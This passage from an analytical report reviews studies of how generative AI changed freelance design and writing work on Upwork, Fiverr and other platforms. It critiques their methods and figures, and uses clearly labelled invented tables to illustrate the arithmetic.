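Liu and colleagues' broad definition of image work probably biases their estimate towards zero. They built the image group from skill combinations that included at least one image-related tag, roughly 76,000 of 485,000. An online shop's post for a developer who also knows Photoshop would fall into this group. Including such jobs, which mostly involve other work, dilutes any effect on design jobs.

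Starting the AI period too early or too late also makes the estimated effect smaller. According to Demirci and colleagues, the three main image tools opened to the public between July and September 2022. An AI period that starts in April 2022 includes a few months when hardly any client could use one. The December 2022 start counts July to November 2022 as "before", even though clients already had the tools.

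Both teams' results fit a loss of about 4% to 11% of posts in the first year. The negative binomial estimate is a 12% fall, with a margin of error from about 4% to 18%, and the second test by Liu and colleagues is consistent with a fall of up to 11%. A loss near the lower end seems more likely, given the pooled shares.

### How a 17% fall in posts can go with a 2% fall in jobs

Even if 17% were the right figure for the drop in posts, the number of jobs each freelancer gets could fall by much less, partly because many posts never lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded as few as 25% of the posts on the platform they studied. Completed jobs would fall less than posts if the missing posts came mostly from clients who were unlikely to hire, or if the remaining clients had more bidders to choose from and hired more often.

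Another reason is that some freelancers leave, so the remaining jobs are spread over fewer people. Hui and colleagues could only see profiles that were still open and searchable in April 2023, so their averages leave out anyone who had closed an account by then.

The numbers in the next table are invented, but the starting point matches the Upwork average of 0.42 jobs a month. The table assumes that the people who leave had an average amount of work.

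| | Posts | Share awarded | Jobs | Freelancers | Jobs each | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 600 | 0.417 | |
| Posts fall 17%, nothing else changes | 830 | 25% | 208 | 600 | 0.346 | −17% |
| Clients also award a few more of their posts | 830 | 28% | 232 | 600 | 0.387 | −7% |
| And 30 freelancers close their accounts | 830 | 28% | 232 | 570 | 0.408 | −2% |

Two small changes, a three-point rise in the award rate and the loss of one freelancer in twenty, are enough to turn a 17% drop into a 2% drop. Someone who studied only the remaining freelancers in the last row would conclude that little had happened, even though 30 people had lost all their work on the platform.

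Some designers do seem to leave. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, who found that low-tier designers quit a crowdsourcing platform when image-generating AI threatened their work. The evidence on award rates is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that in language-related work, the total value of contracts fell by about 32% while posts fell by about 22%, which is the opposite of the assumption in the table. So the award rate might not have risen for designers either, in which case exits would have to explain more of the gap.

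For the two reasons already given, the fall in jobs per designer was probably nearer 3% to 6% than 2%, and the fall in posts was probably smaller than 17%. The gap between them is therefore probably narrower than the original estimates imply. The jobs figure also covers only Upwork, and the posts may come from another platform.

### Design compared with copywriting

Text work shows a much clearer fall. All four teams measured it, and each found a loss after ChatGPT.

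| Measure | Design or image work | Writing or language work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per freelancer, Hui and colleagues | −2.1% | −2.0% |
| The same, negative binomial model | −2.8% | −14% |
| Earnings per freelancer, Hui and colleagues | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Posts, Demirci and colleagues | −18.5% (graphic design) | −30% |
| Posts, Liu and colleagues | No detectable change | −22% |
| Posts, Teutloff and colleagues | Mostly in the comparison group | −24% |

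The main Upwork estimates are almost identical for designers and writers, but the similarity may be partly an artifact of the arcsinh transformation. Hui and colleagues take it as reassurance that their method works. However, when they fitted a negative binomial model to the same data, they estimated that writers' jobs fell by about 14% and designers' by about 3%, which is much closer to what the other teams found.

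The 22% drop in posts that Liu and colleagues report covers all submarkets whose skills are close to what language models do, including programming. They treated the change in the logarithm as a percentage, and converting it exactly gives 20%. Freelancers' bids fell by less than posts, so the average post drew about 14% more bids. Posts fell by roughly 26% in low-budget submarkets and 17% in high-budget ones, which fits the expectation that small contracts would disappear first.

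Teutloff and colleagues looked at text work in the most detail. They grouped more than 3 million posts from a global platform, collected between January 2021 and September 2023, into 116 clusters by skill. The team and the language model GPT-4o then sorted the clusters by what ChatGPT could do at its release. A cluster counted as substitutable if a non-expert using a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. It counted as complementary if only an expert could do the work well, but could do it in half the time with AI. The remaining clusters were classed as unaffected and used as the comparison group. This gave 12 substitutable clusters, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected.

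Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. Most of that gap is growth that writers and translators missed, because unaffected posts grew by 17%. The researchers calculated an absolute fall of 7% by adding the two percentages, but compounding them gives 11%.

That average covers large differences between kinds of writing. Posts for "About us" pages fell by 59%, and posts for property descriptions and similar real estate writing by 52%. Blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell by 20%, and translation between Western European languages by 23%. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant fall. An "About us" page is a good example of routine creative production because it has a familiar format and the client already knows the facts, whereas a novel is not routine in this way.

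Most of the decline was in short jobs. Posts for substitutable work that clients expected to take three weeks or less fell by 25%, while posts for longer projects fell by smaller amounts that were not statistically significant. If design follows the same pattern, short jobs such as small flyers and simple logos would decline first.

Clients on this platform can say whether they want a novice, an intermediate or a veteran. In the substitutable clusters, posts fell by 17% for novices, 24% for intermediates and 26% for veterans, but these differences are within the margin of error. In the complementary clusters, which cover work that AI could not do alone, such as web design and programming, posts for novices fell by 15%, while posts for the other two groups barely changed. These figures show the experience level clients asked for, not who they hired.

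Teutloff and colleagues put most graphic design in the unaffected group, which serves as the comparison, because the version of ChatGPT released in November 2022 could not make images. But image generators had already arrived and could have reduced posts in this group too, making it a poor comparison. When they removed every cluster with graphic design among its important skills, the result barely changed. This is mild evidence that design posts on that platform did not collapse in the first year, though design may be too small a part of the 45 clusters to shift the average.

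Writers lost more than designers because ChatGPT was free and clients could paste its text straight onto a website. The image tools of 2022 often misspelled words inside pictures and could not supply a logo as clean outlines that a printer can use. A client who wanted a poster with a date and an address still needed somebody to add them. These limitations are much less severe now, so the gap between writers' and designers' losses in 2023 is a poor guide to the gap today.

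The fall in posts also changes the mix of jobs on offer. For writing, coding and engineering, Demirci and colleagues found that employers who posted both before and after ChatGPT raised their maximum budgets by 5.7%, relative to manual-intensive work, and that each post drew 8.6% more bids. The average budget can rise without anyone being paid more, for example if the $50 jobs disappear and the $500 jobs stay.

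### What the data leave out

All four datasets end between April and September 2023, when image generators had been public for about a year and their effects were still growing. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary by Hui and colleagues of their own work, reports that losses of jobs and earnings kept widening over the six to eight months they could observe after release. The estimated fall in image posts also grew, from 13% in the period before ChatGPT's release to 17% over the full year. Image tools have improved greatly since then, so these numbers are better treated as early estimates than as the size of the effect in 2026.

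Newer publications have not filled this gap for design. The 2025 journal article by Hannane and colleagues still reports the 17% fall, and the latest version of the paper by Liu and colleagues still uses data up to August 2023. In June 2025, Upwork published an analysis of more than 130 categories of work over the previous six months. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports the company's conclusion that AI was replacing freelancers in a limited set of jobs. Freelancers who spent at least a quarter of their work on coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Upwork has a commercial interest in telling freelancers that they still have a future on the platform. Stephany is less optimistic about design in his April 2026 overview, which lists simple graphic design with translation and basic copywriting among the hardest-hit kinds of work.

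Some designers are missing from the data or misclassified in ways that hide losses. Hui and colleagues could not see closed accounts or private profiles. They took each person's occupation from their April 2023 profile, so a logo designer who had switched to video editing by then would count as a video editor for the whole period and fall in the comparison group. They kept only people with a single occupation, about 85% of the total, which excludes designers who also write copy.

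None of the four studies measures work outside the platform. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that freelancers rarely use several platforms at once and that clients seldom treat online and offline hiring as interchangeable. That research makes it less likely that the missing jobs moved elsewhere, but it predates generative AI. A designer who lost small jobs online might also have picked up work from local firms.

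The studies also cover the cheapest work poorly. Three of the four teams counted job posts, but a client who buys a $20 logo package on a site like Fiverr chooses from sellers' listings and never posts a job. If AI took this kind of work first, as the low-budget results suggest it might, the studies that counted posts would miss much of the loss.

The earlier platform research also does not observe the firms that post the jobs, according to *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending that uses Ramp's data. The falls in posts therefore do not show what clients did instead, including what share of the lost work went to AI or whether those clients now pay for AI at all.

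## What businesses now spend on freelancers and ask them to do

Company payment records can show some of what clients did after they stopped posting jobs, such as whether they stopped paying a freelance platform and subscribed to an AI tool. *Payrolls to Prompts*, by Ryan Stevens, director of applied science at Ramp, uses such records. Ramp issues company cards and handles supplier bills, so its data include bank transfers as well as card payments.

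### Payments by firms that use Ramp

Stevens followed firms from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, including only those that had paid a freelance platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The study covers seven freelance platforms, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and two AI suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The share of these firms' spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

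Most of the AI spending cannot have come out of freelance budgets. Freelance platforms' share of firms' spending fell by 0.52 percentage points, less than a fifth of the share that now goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The platforms' share fell partly because the firms' other spending grew. In dollars, the firms' spending on the platforms began to shrink steadily only around the third quarter of 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT came out.

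The number of firms that stopped spending on freelance platforms is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have stopped anyway. A company that bought a logo and a website in spring 2022 may not have needed either in 2025. Ramp's data start in 2021, which is too late to show how many clients leave over three ordinary years. The sample also leaves out firms that first tried a platform after mid-2022, so it includes firms that left but few that joined.

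### How $1 of freelance work became $0.03 of AI

To estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to platforms in the second quarter of 2022. The idea was that firms that relied most on freelancers had most to gain from trying AI. Two difference-in-differences estimates then compared each group with the firms that relied on freelancers least, one for platform spending and one for AI spending. Dividing one by the other gives the rates of $0.03 and $0.30 mentioned earlier:

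AI spending per freelance dollar cut = extra rise in AI's share ÷ extra fall in platforms' share

| Group | Extra fall in platforms' share | Extra rise in AI's share | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied most on freelancers | 15 points | 0.8 points | $0.03 |
| Next group | 2 points | About 0.6 points, implied by the rate | $0.30 |

The figures in the first row are slightly inconsistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the paper's claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper also fits $0.04 to $0.05 better than $0.03, which would make AI 33 times cheaper.

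A bigger problem is that AI's share rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, although one cut its platform spending more than seven times as much as the other. The second group's rate is ten times higher almost entirely because it cut less. If firms were replacing freelancers with AI at a roughly fixed price, the deeper cuts should have come with much more AI spending. An AI subscription may cost the same whether it replaces one freelancer or ten, or the cuts may have had other causes. Either way, a firm that spends $1,000 on freelancers can't use these rates to predict what it would spend on AI.

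The comparison also leaves out any AI spending common to all the firms. Suppose the firms that relied least on freelancers raised AI's share by 2 points and those that relied most raised it by 2.8. The comparison would count only the extra 0.8 points. But if the second group used all of its AI in place of freelancers, the true rate would be 2.8 ÷ 15, or $0.19.

It is not clear how unusual the top group is. The paper calls the groups quartiles, which would put a quarter of the firms in each, but describes the top one as firms with at least 75% of their spending on platforms. Few companies spend that large a share on platforms, since platforms received less than 1% of overall spending.

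The most reliant firms were also cutting back before ChatGPT. Platforms took a significantly larger share of their spending in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens acknowledges this and replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted. That is a fair answer, but some of the later fall may be the earlier trend continuing. The paper also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November and counts effects from July, so the first quarter it treats as affected by AI ended two months before the release.

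For design, the list of AI suppliers is a bigger limitation than the dates. It omits Canva, Adobe and Midjourney, which clients may well use instead of a designer. It also omits Google, Microsoft and Meta, because Stevens could not separate payments for their AI from payments for their other products. If a restaurant chain cut $1,000 of freelance design a year and paid OpenAI $30 and Canva $150, the method would record $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar cut, but the chain would have spent $0.18.

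The payments also don't show what the freelancers did. A firm that stopped hiring a programmer on Upwork looks the same in the data as one that stopped buying flyers there, or one that began paying its Upwork designer directly. The study therefore can't separate design from the other freelance work in its estimate.

Stevens works for Ramp, which uses research like this to promote its data. Ramp also says in its summary that companies are keeping or reinvesting the savings, but the payment data do not show this. The paper is more careful, warning that its results do not imply a fall in total demand for labour. Businesses do appear to be moving away from freelance platforms, since the platforms report it too, but how much they paid for AI to replace freelance work is much less certain.

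### Fewer clients, spending more each

Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in the third quarter of 2026, 25.8% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026). Average spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. Together, these changes imply that total spending fell about 16%. Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell 24.7%.

Average spending per buyer could have risen without anyone spending more, if the buyers who left had been spending less than average. The figures imply that Fiverr had about 3.2 million buyers a year earlier, who spent an average of $330. If the buyers who left had been spending about $208 each, and everyone who stayed spent the same as before, the average would have risen to $373. In practice, some buyers who stayed probably spent more and others less.

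Upwork has fewer, larger clients. In its third-quarter 2026 remarks to investors, Upwork (2026) reported record spending of $5,418 per active client, up 8% in a year, and record spending per contract, up 9%. Clients spent $914 million on the platform in the quarter.

A year earlier, Upwork had 794,000 active clients who spent an average of $5,036 each (Upwork, 2025), for a total of $4.0 billion a year, or $1.0 billion a quarter. If spending over the latest twelve months was between that $4.0 billion and four times the latest quarter's spending, Upwork had roughly 675,000 to 740,000 clients in September 2026, 7% to 15% fewer than a year earlier. By similar arithmetic, the number of contracts fell by about 16%, since quarterly spending was about 9% lower and each contract was 9% larger.

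Fiverr blames both AI and search engines for its loss of buyers. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that in July, chief executive Micha Kaufman said AI was absorbing high-volume, low-value tasks while creating a need for longer projects. The company lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from $380–420 million to $356–372 million and pointed to persistent weakness in the categories most exposed to AI automation (Fiverr, 2026). By October, Kaufman was stressing search traffic: "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem." Finance chief Esti Levy-Dadon still attributed the loss of buyers mainly to the decline in low-value work, and partly to search.

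Upwork's management gave the same two reasons for its weaker client numbers in the second quarter, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Chief executive Hayden Brown said that lower-complexity work continued to shift toward automation (Upwork, 2026).

The two causes overlap. A café owner who asks an AI assistant how to get a flyer, instead of searching Google for a designer, may never see a Fiverr listing. Fiverr would count that as lost search traffic, but the owner might have hired someone after seeing a listing. A company can hope to win back traffic, for instance by making its sellers available inside ChatGPT and Claude, as both platforms now do. It can do much less about clients who no longer need a designer, so executives have some reason to emphasize search when they talk to investors.

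Fiverr projects of $1,000 or more in graphics and design grew by a mid-teens percentage over the year. Graphics and design and programming were the strongest categories for large projects, but Edgeman also reports that growth in both categories slowed in the third quarter.

However, large projects are still a small part of Fiverr, making up 16% of the value of completed projects over the previous year, up from 15% a quarter earlier. Spending on projects below $1,000 fell by about 19% if large projects did not grow at all, and by about 20% if they all grew by 15%. A year earlier, Fiverr (2025) had said that complex projects were supporting its marketplace revenue, but since then they have not been big enough to make up for the decline in small jobs.

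On Upwork, spending on freelancers with AI skills rose 55% to $112 million in the quarter, about 12% of the total. If total spending was $1.0 billion a year earlier, spending on all other freelancers fell by about 14%. Some of this difference may come from relabelling, because a designer who adds AI skills to a profile can move into the AI group without doing different work.

### What clients still post on Upwork

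The fullest recent account of what clients ask for is *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), produced by Upwork and its partner. It compares Upwork posts with about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model sorted the conversations into Upwork's work categories so that both datasets use the same labels. The team left out schoolwork and conversations that fitted no category.

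| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share since first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −0.14 points |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | 5.2% | −0.68 points |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | −0.14 points |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 points |
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 points |

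The same change in percentage points is a larger relative change for a category that started with a smaller share. Graphic design lost about 1% of its share, while art and illustration, which started from a much smaller base, lost 11%. Web and mobile design lost 12% of its share and content writing lost 31%, while video and animation gained 16%.

Branding and logo design is a separate category. It was not among the fifteen biggest gains or the fifteen biggest losses, so its share moved by less than a tenth of a point. Without knowing the category's size, we can't tell whether that change is trivial or considerable.

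Chin and colleagues read the contrast between the two sets of data as a sign that clients still want people for visual production and finished work. The graphic design figures fit that reading. But the conversations come only from individual consumer accounts, so they leave out companies' business accounts and all use of Canva, Midjourney and other design tools. ChatGPT also handles vastly more conversations than Upwork does posts, so 2.3% of ChatGPT conversations represents far more design requests than 10.5% of Upwork posts.

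Heavy ChatGPT use does not reliably go with losses. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories followed the expected pattern, in which work that was relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work that was relatively rare in ChatGPT gained it. Of the other 20, 14 lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for that work. In the more recent data, web and mobile design also appears to have lost share despite little ChatGPT use. Clients may be using other software for it, or they may want less of it.

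Three of the study's six researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the AI, and three work for Upwork, which earns its money when clients hire people. Both companies benefit if AI appears to create freelance work instead of replacing it. The paper discloses many of its limits, including that it cannot show whether ChatGPT use caused any change in posts.

### A steady share of a shrinking total

Graphic design's share of Upwork posts barely moved, but the number of posts could still have fallen. If total posts on the platform fall by a sixth, a category that keeps its share also loses a sixth of its posts.

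Chin and colleagues do not give the total number of posts, but they report that content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall after early 2023, so the total also fell. The table starts from an invented total of 100,000 posts and assumes a 16% fall from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, as in the estimate for contracts above.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
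|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 84,000 | −16% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10,610 | 8,795 | −17% |
| Web and mobile design | 5,840 | 4,334 | −26% |
| Video and animation | 8,600 | 8,383 | −3% |

On these assumptions, even video and animation, one of the biggest gainers of share, would have had slightly fewer posts than before. Its posts would have grown only if total posts had fallen by less than 14%. Posts could have fallen by a quite different amount from contracts, since clients award only some of their posts. But graphic designers on Upwork would have kept as many posts as before only if the total had hardly fallen, which seems unlikely given the loss of clients.

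### Why average budgets rise as small jobs disappear

The paper has stronger evidence on project size. The 52% gap in fixed-price budgets mentioned earlier comes from this paper and is between AI-related posts and others from the same category and month. The gap was about 70% before adjusting for category and month. Upwork's software labelled a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted someone to improve AI output.

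These are the budgets clients post, which may differ from what they pay, and they cover every kind of work on Upwork. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the largest group of tasks in AI-related posts in 2025, at 17.8%, so the 52% is not specific to design. Comparing posts within a category only partly solves this problem, because a $30 flyer and a $3,000 set of conference graphics can both count as graphic design.

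AI-related posts contained slightly more different tasks on average than other posts (3.35 versus 3.19), but the larger difference was in which tasks clients combined. Pairs of tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in others. This difference was particularly large in creative production, where some clients now want AI-generated video, ordinary video editing and motion graphics from the same person.

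Combining several tasks into one job can raise the average budget per job even when clients spend less overall. For example, a shop that used to post four separate jobs for a product launch might now make the flyer and product copy with AI, then hire one video editor to make both the launch video and matching banners.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | Flyer $100, banners $100, product copy $80, video $500 | Video with banners, $650 |
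| Number of posts | 4 | 1 |
| Average budget | $195 | $650 |
| Total spending | $780 | $650 |

The average budget has more than tripled, but the shop spends 17% less overall. The video editor earns $150 more, while the people who used to make the flyer, banners and copy lose a combined $280.

Upwork and Fiverr have reported record spending per contract and a growing number of complex projects. Video editors might be busier than ever. But hourly rates for AI-related work are barely higher than for comparable work, so freelancers who win the broader projects seem to gain mostly by working more hours.

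## Whether skill and reputation protect a freelance designer

Larger projects would favour experienced designers if clients still paid extra for experience, but predictions differ on whether they will. One prediction is that AI takes the simplest, cheapest jobs and doesn't affect the best designers, because their clients pay for judgement. The other is that AI improves weak designers' work more than strong designers' work, so the best lose their premium. The second prediction has some support from experiments. Hui and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped the least skilled workers most.

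The café examples show how the predictions differ. In the first café, AI replaced the overseas freelancer, as the cheap-bottom prediction implies. The second café's owner kept the local freelancer at $250 because the overseas freelancer's flyer, worth $210 to the owner, was not good enough. If AI tools let the overseas freelancer make a flyer worth more than $285 to the owner, the owner would switch, and the better designer would lose the job to the overseas freelancer.

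### Losses among designers with strong records

After image generators appeared, Upwork designers lost about 2% of their jobs and 5% of their earnings on average. Hui and colleagues tested whether designers with better records lost less. The table applies their estimates for six measures of a designer's record to a weaker and a stronger example of each.

| Measure | Examples | Change in jobs | Change in earnings | Clear difference? |
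|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings on Upwork | $1,000 / $10,000 | −2.9% / −5.3% | −7.7% / −14.4% | Yes |
| Experience level that past clients asked for | Entry / expert | −0.1% / −3.0% | +3.0% / −5.2% | Yes |
| Success rate | 0% / 100% | −0.8% / −3.0% | −0.6% / −8.7% | Yes |
| Hourly rate | $10 / $50 | −1.7% / −2.5% | −4.2% / −6.3% | No |
| Upwork's "Top Rated" badge | Without / with | −1.7% / −2.1% | −3.4% / −6.7% | No |
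| Number of past jobs | 5 / 50 | −0.2% / +0.7% | −1.0% / +0.6% | No |

No measure of skill or reputation clearly protected designers, and three were associated with larger losses. The Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, concludes that AI disproportionately hurt highly skilled freelancers, but the paper it summarizes calls this evidence only suggestive.

INFORMS's press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), makes the effect sound far larger. It reports that each 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a 1.7% drop in monthly income. Those figures are for writers, and the paper uses the same wording for designers, with drops of 1.1% and 3.3%. Taken literally, this means a designer who had earned twice as much as a colleague would see an additional drop in job opportunities of over 100%, which is impossible.

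The mistake is in the units. Hui and colleagues applied arcsinh to past earnings as well as to the outcomes, so both work roughly like logarithms. The estimate for designers' jobs is:

change in arcsinh(jobs) = 0.054 − 0.011 × arcsinh(past earnings)

A 1% increase in past earnings is associated with about 0.011% fewer jobs. Doubling past earnings is associated with about 0.8% fewer jobs and 2.3% less income.

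The arcsinh transformation also makes busy designers' losses look larger. If every designer lost 10% of their jobs, the transformed count would fall by about 0.10 for a designer who averages four jobs a month, but by only about 0.02 on average for one who gets a single job every five months. The busy designer's loss would look more than five times as large. This can't be the whole explanation, since designers with many past jobs should also have been busy, and they lost no more than others. Still, the evidence that strong designers lost a larger share of their work is weaker than the evidence that they lost work too.

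The success rate averages 62%, with a standard deviation of 46 points, which is roughly what one would see if a third of freelancers were recorded at zero and most of the rest were near 100%. Many of the zeros are probably newcomers without a score, so this row may compare new freelancers with established ones. The success rates, badges and hourly rates also come from April 2023, after the image tools arrived.

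Hui and colleagues suggest that strong designers might lose more because their jobs may be easier for AI to replace, or because weaker designers may have adopted AI faster. Better-rated freelancers also charged more per job and did not cut their prices significantly after AI arrived.

### What predicts who gets hired

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested the levelling prediction with much more recent data in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. If labor is becoming commoditized, clients should care less about human capital (a worker's skills, education and experience) and more about price.

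The sample comes from 201,857 searchable Upwork profiles collected in March 2026. It includes the 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. These freelancers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In a typical quarter, just over half of them started no contracts.

The researchers divided each profile into four blocks: self-presentation (title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation (past contracts, client feedback and badges) and the posted hourly rate. A language model turned the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter.

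For each quarter, they then fitted a model that predicts a freelancer's demand, measured as log(1 + contracts), from the four blocks. They predicted each freelancer's demand with a model fitted on other freelancers. The predictions explained about a third of the differences in demand between freelancers.

The next step was to divide each prediction among the blocks. Suppose a model predicts a demand of 1.0 with no information about a freelancer, 1.4 with only the skill signals, 1.1 with only the price, and 1.6 with both. The skill signals add 0.4 on their own and 0.5 on top of the price, so they get the average, 0.45, which is called a Shapley value. The same calculation gives price 0.15. With four blocks, this takes 16 models per quarter, one for each combination of blocks.

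Finally, Siddiq and Zhang used difference-in-differences to compare how the Shapley values changed after ChatGPT's release in types of work with high and low AI exposure. The table gives the difference between translation, the most exposed type of work, and work with no exposure.

| | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of the three skill blocks combined | −7.8% | −10.1% |
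| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand gap between strong and weak profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand gap between expensive and cheap freelancers | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

The researchers conclude that clients in exposed categories increasingly put less weight on skill signals and more on price. The movement towards cheaper freelancers supports this reading. If clients had instead come to treat a high price as a sign of quality, price would also have become a better predictor, but demand would have moved towards expensive freelancers.

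The 7.8% is weaker evidence of commoditization than it looks. By construction, the four Shapley values add up to a freelancer's predicted demand minus the average. When translation contracts fall, the four blocks together must fall by about as much, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile title such as "legal translator" reflects a freelancer's occupation as well as their skill. If clients order fewer translations, such titles will predict fewer contracts, and the skill blocks will lose importance even if clients choose among translators as before. An hourly rate reveals much less about occupation, so less of the fall would show up in the price block.

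The finding that the gap between strong and weak profiles narrowed has a similar weakness. Suppose freelancers with strong profiles win four contracts a quarter and those with weak profiles win one every two quarters, for an average close to the sample's 2.17. If everyone in an exposed category loses 12% of their contracts, log(1 + contracts) falls by about 0.10 for the strong group and 0.04 for the weak one, so the gap narrows by 0.06 and the average falls by 0.07. The paper's estimates are 0.064 and 0.073, so an equal percentage loss for everyone could produce both results even if clients valued skill as much as before.

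This objection is weaker for price, because expensive and cheap freelancers probably differed much less in how many contracts they won. The shift towards cheaper freelancers is therefore the paper's best evidence for commoditization, but it is clear only in the final year.

Siddiq and Zhang also shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 types of work 2,000 times to see how often chance would produce similar results. In the final year, 12% of the shuffles gave a price effect at least as large as the real one, and 17% gave a skill effect at least as large. Only 0.5% gave both effects in the expected direction and at least as large as the real ones. The two results are fairly persuasive together, but not separately.

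### Where designers fall on the exposure scale

| Type of work on Upwork | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.800 |
| Copywriting | 0.615 |
| Web and mobile design | 0.367 |
| Video and animation | 0.139 |
| Art and illustration | 0.050 |
| Graphic design, logo design, presentations | 0.000 |

The scores count only work that a language model alone could speed up, not work that image generators can do. Graphic designers score zero, so Siddiq and Zhang put them in the comparison group.

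We therefore can't tell from the study whether clients now treat logo designers as interchangeable. If image tools made design work interchangeable too, the estimated effects are too small. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes graphic and logo design as apparently safe for now, but the zero score does not support that. The closest evidence for a designer is what happened to copywriters, who also sell short pieces made to a brief, and to web designers, who score about halfway up the scale.

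The levelling prediction also seems plausible for logos because a client can see the finished design. Someone choosing between two attractive logos may not care which designer has more reviews. Reputation probably matters more for a large branding project, where the client has to pay before seeing much of the work.

### How designers have responded

Designers can also protect themselves by changing what they sell. In *Threatened by AI*, Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2022) studied a contest site that introduced an AI system for simple logos, which clients could use instead of holding a contest among human designers. The study came out two weeks before ChatGPT, and its AI system was much more limited than current image tools, so it is best read as evidence about an earlier period.

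Some designers who had mostly entered the cheaper, simple contests left the site, while others kept entering them. Designers who had also entered complex logo contests or contests for other products moved towards the complex ones. Successful designers submitted more entries to each contest and made their designs more complex and emotional. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests without changing the quality of their work.

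In Maryland Smith's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers' Jobs* (2022), Viswanathan said that AI had taken a significant part of the lower-tier work, and described AI as emotionally deficient. This fits the prediction that low-priced work is most exposed to AI, but the pattern depended on AI being poor at complex logos. Designers now use AI themselves, and at least one contest site, 48hourslogo, labels AI-assisted entries and lets clients restrict a contest to human work. A weak designer on such a site can use AI to submit better-looking logos than before, which makes the gap between weak and skilled designers more likely to narrow.

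Designers who move from simple contests to complex ones also make the complex ones more crowded. If 40 designers compete for a $1,000 prize, each earns $25 on average. If 20 more join, the average falls to about $17. Experienced designers may therefore lose income to others avoiding competition from AI, even if AI takes none of the complex work.

In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) studied how Upwork freelancers changed their bidding after ChatGPT's release. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, the data cover about 6.6 million monthly records on 312,143 freelancers. Established freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer bids, while total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady.

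In fields where demand fell, such as copywriting and translation, established freelancers were more likely to change field or withdraw. In fields where demand held up better, such as software development, many new freelancers started bidding, particularly from abroad, and established freelancers shifted their bids from contracts worth more than $1,000 to cheaper ones.

The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports instead that freelancers more exposed to AI moved their bids towards higher-value contracts. The two results may be compatible, since the earlier one concerned fields with more competitors and the later one compares freelancers by exposure. Neither is enough to conclude that freelancers in general moved up or down in price.

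The versions also differ on skilled freelancers. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they shifted most towards cheaper jobs, while the published paper finds that they were less likely than others to change field, bid less or move upmarket. In an October 2024 presentation of the research, Yiu and colleagues add that skilled and experienced freelancers were more likely to take up AI within their existing field. That makes sense for designers too, since someone with 200 good reviews for logos would start with none in video editing, but none of the versions gives separate results for design.

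Learning a new skill with AI does not solve this problem. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), a study of freelance knowledge workers, finds that skills learned this way are hard to show to clients because they come without references or other evidence that clients can check. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes freelancers who learn to stay employable this month rather than to develop their abilities over years. It also argues that freelancers' skills could erode if they rely on AI while the market values those skills less, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

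### Why some experts may still gain

Upwork is more optimistic. Its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reports that AI replaces the lowest-value, most transactional jobs, and that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than those who don't. In July 2026, Upwork added that AI was raising the premium on work that depends on judgement.

The 40% gap comes from comparing very different occupations, such as machine-learning engineers and data entry clerks. When the joint study by OpenAI and Upwork compared posts in the same category and month, the gap in posted hourly rates was only 1.5%, so a designer who starts using AI has no reason to expect a 40% rise.

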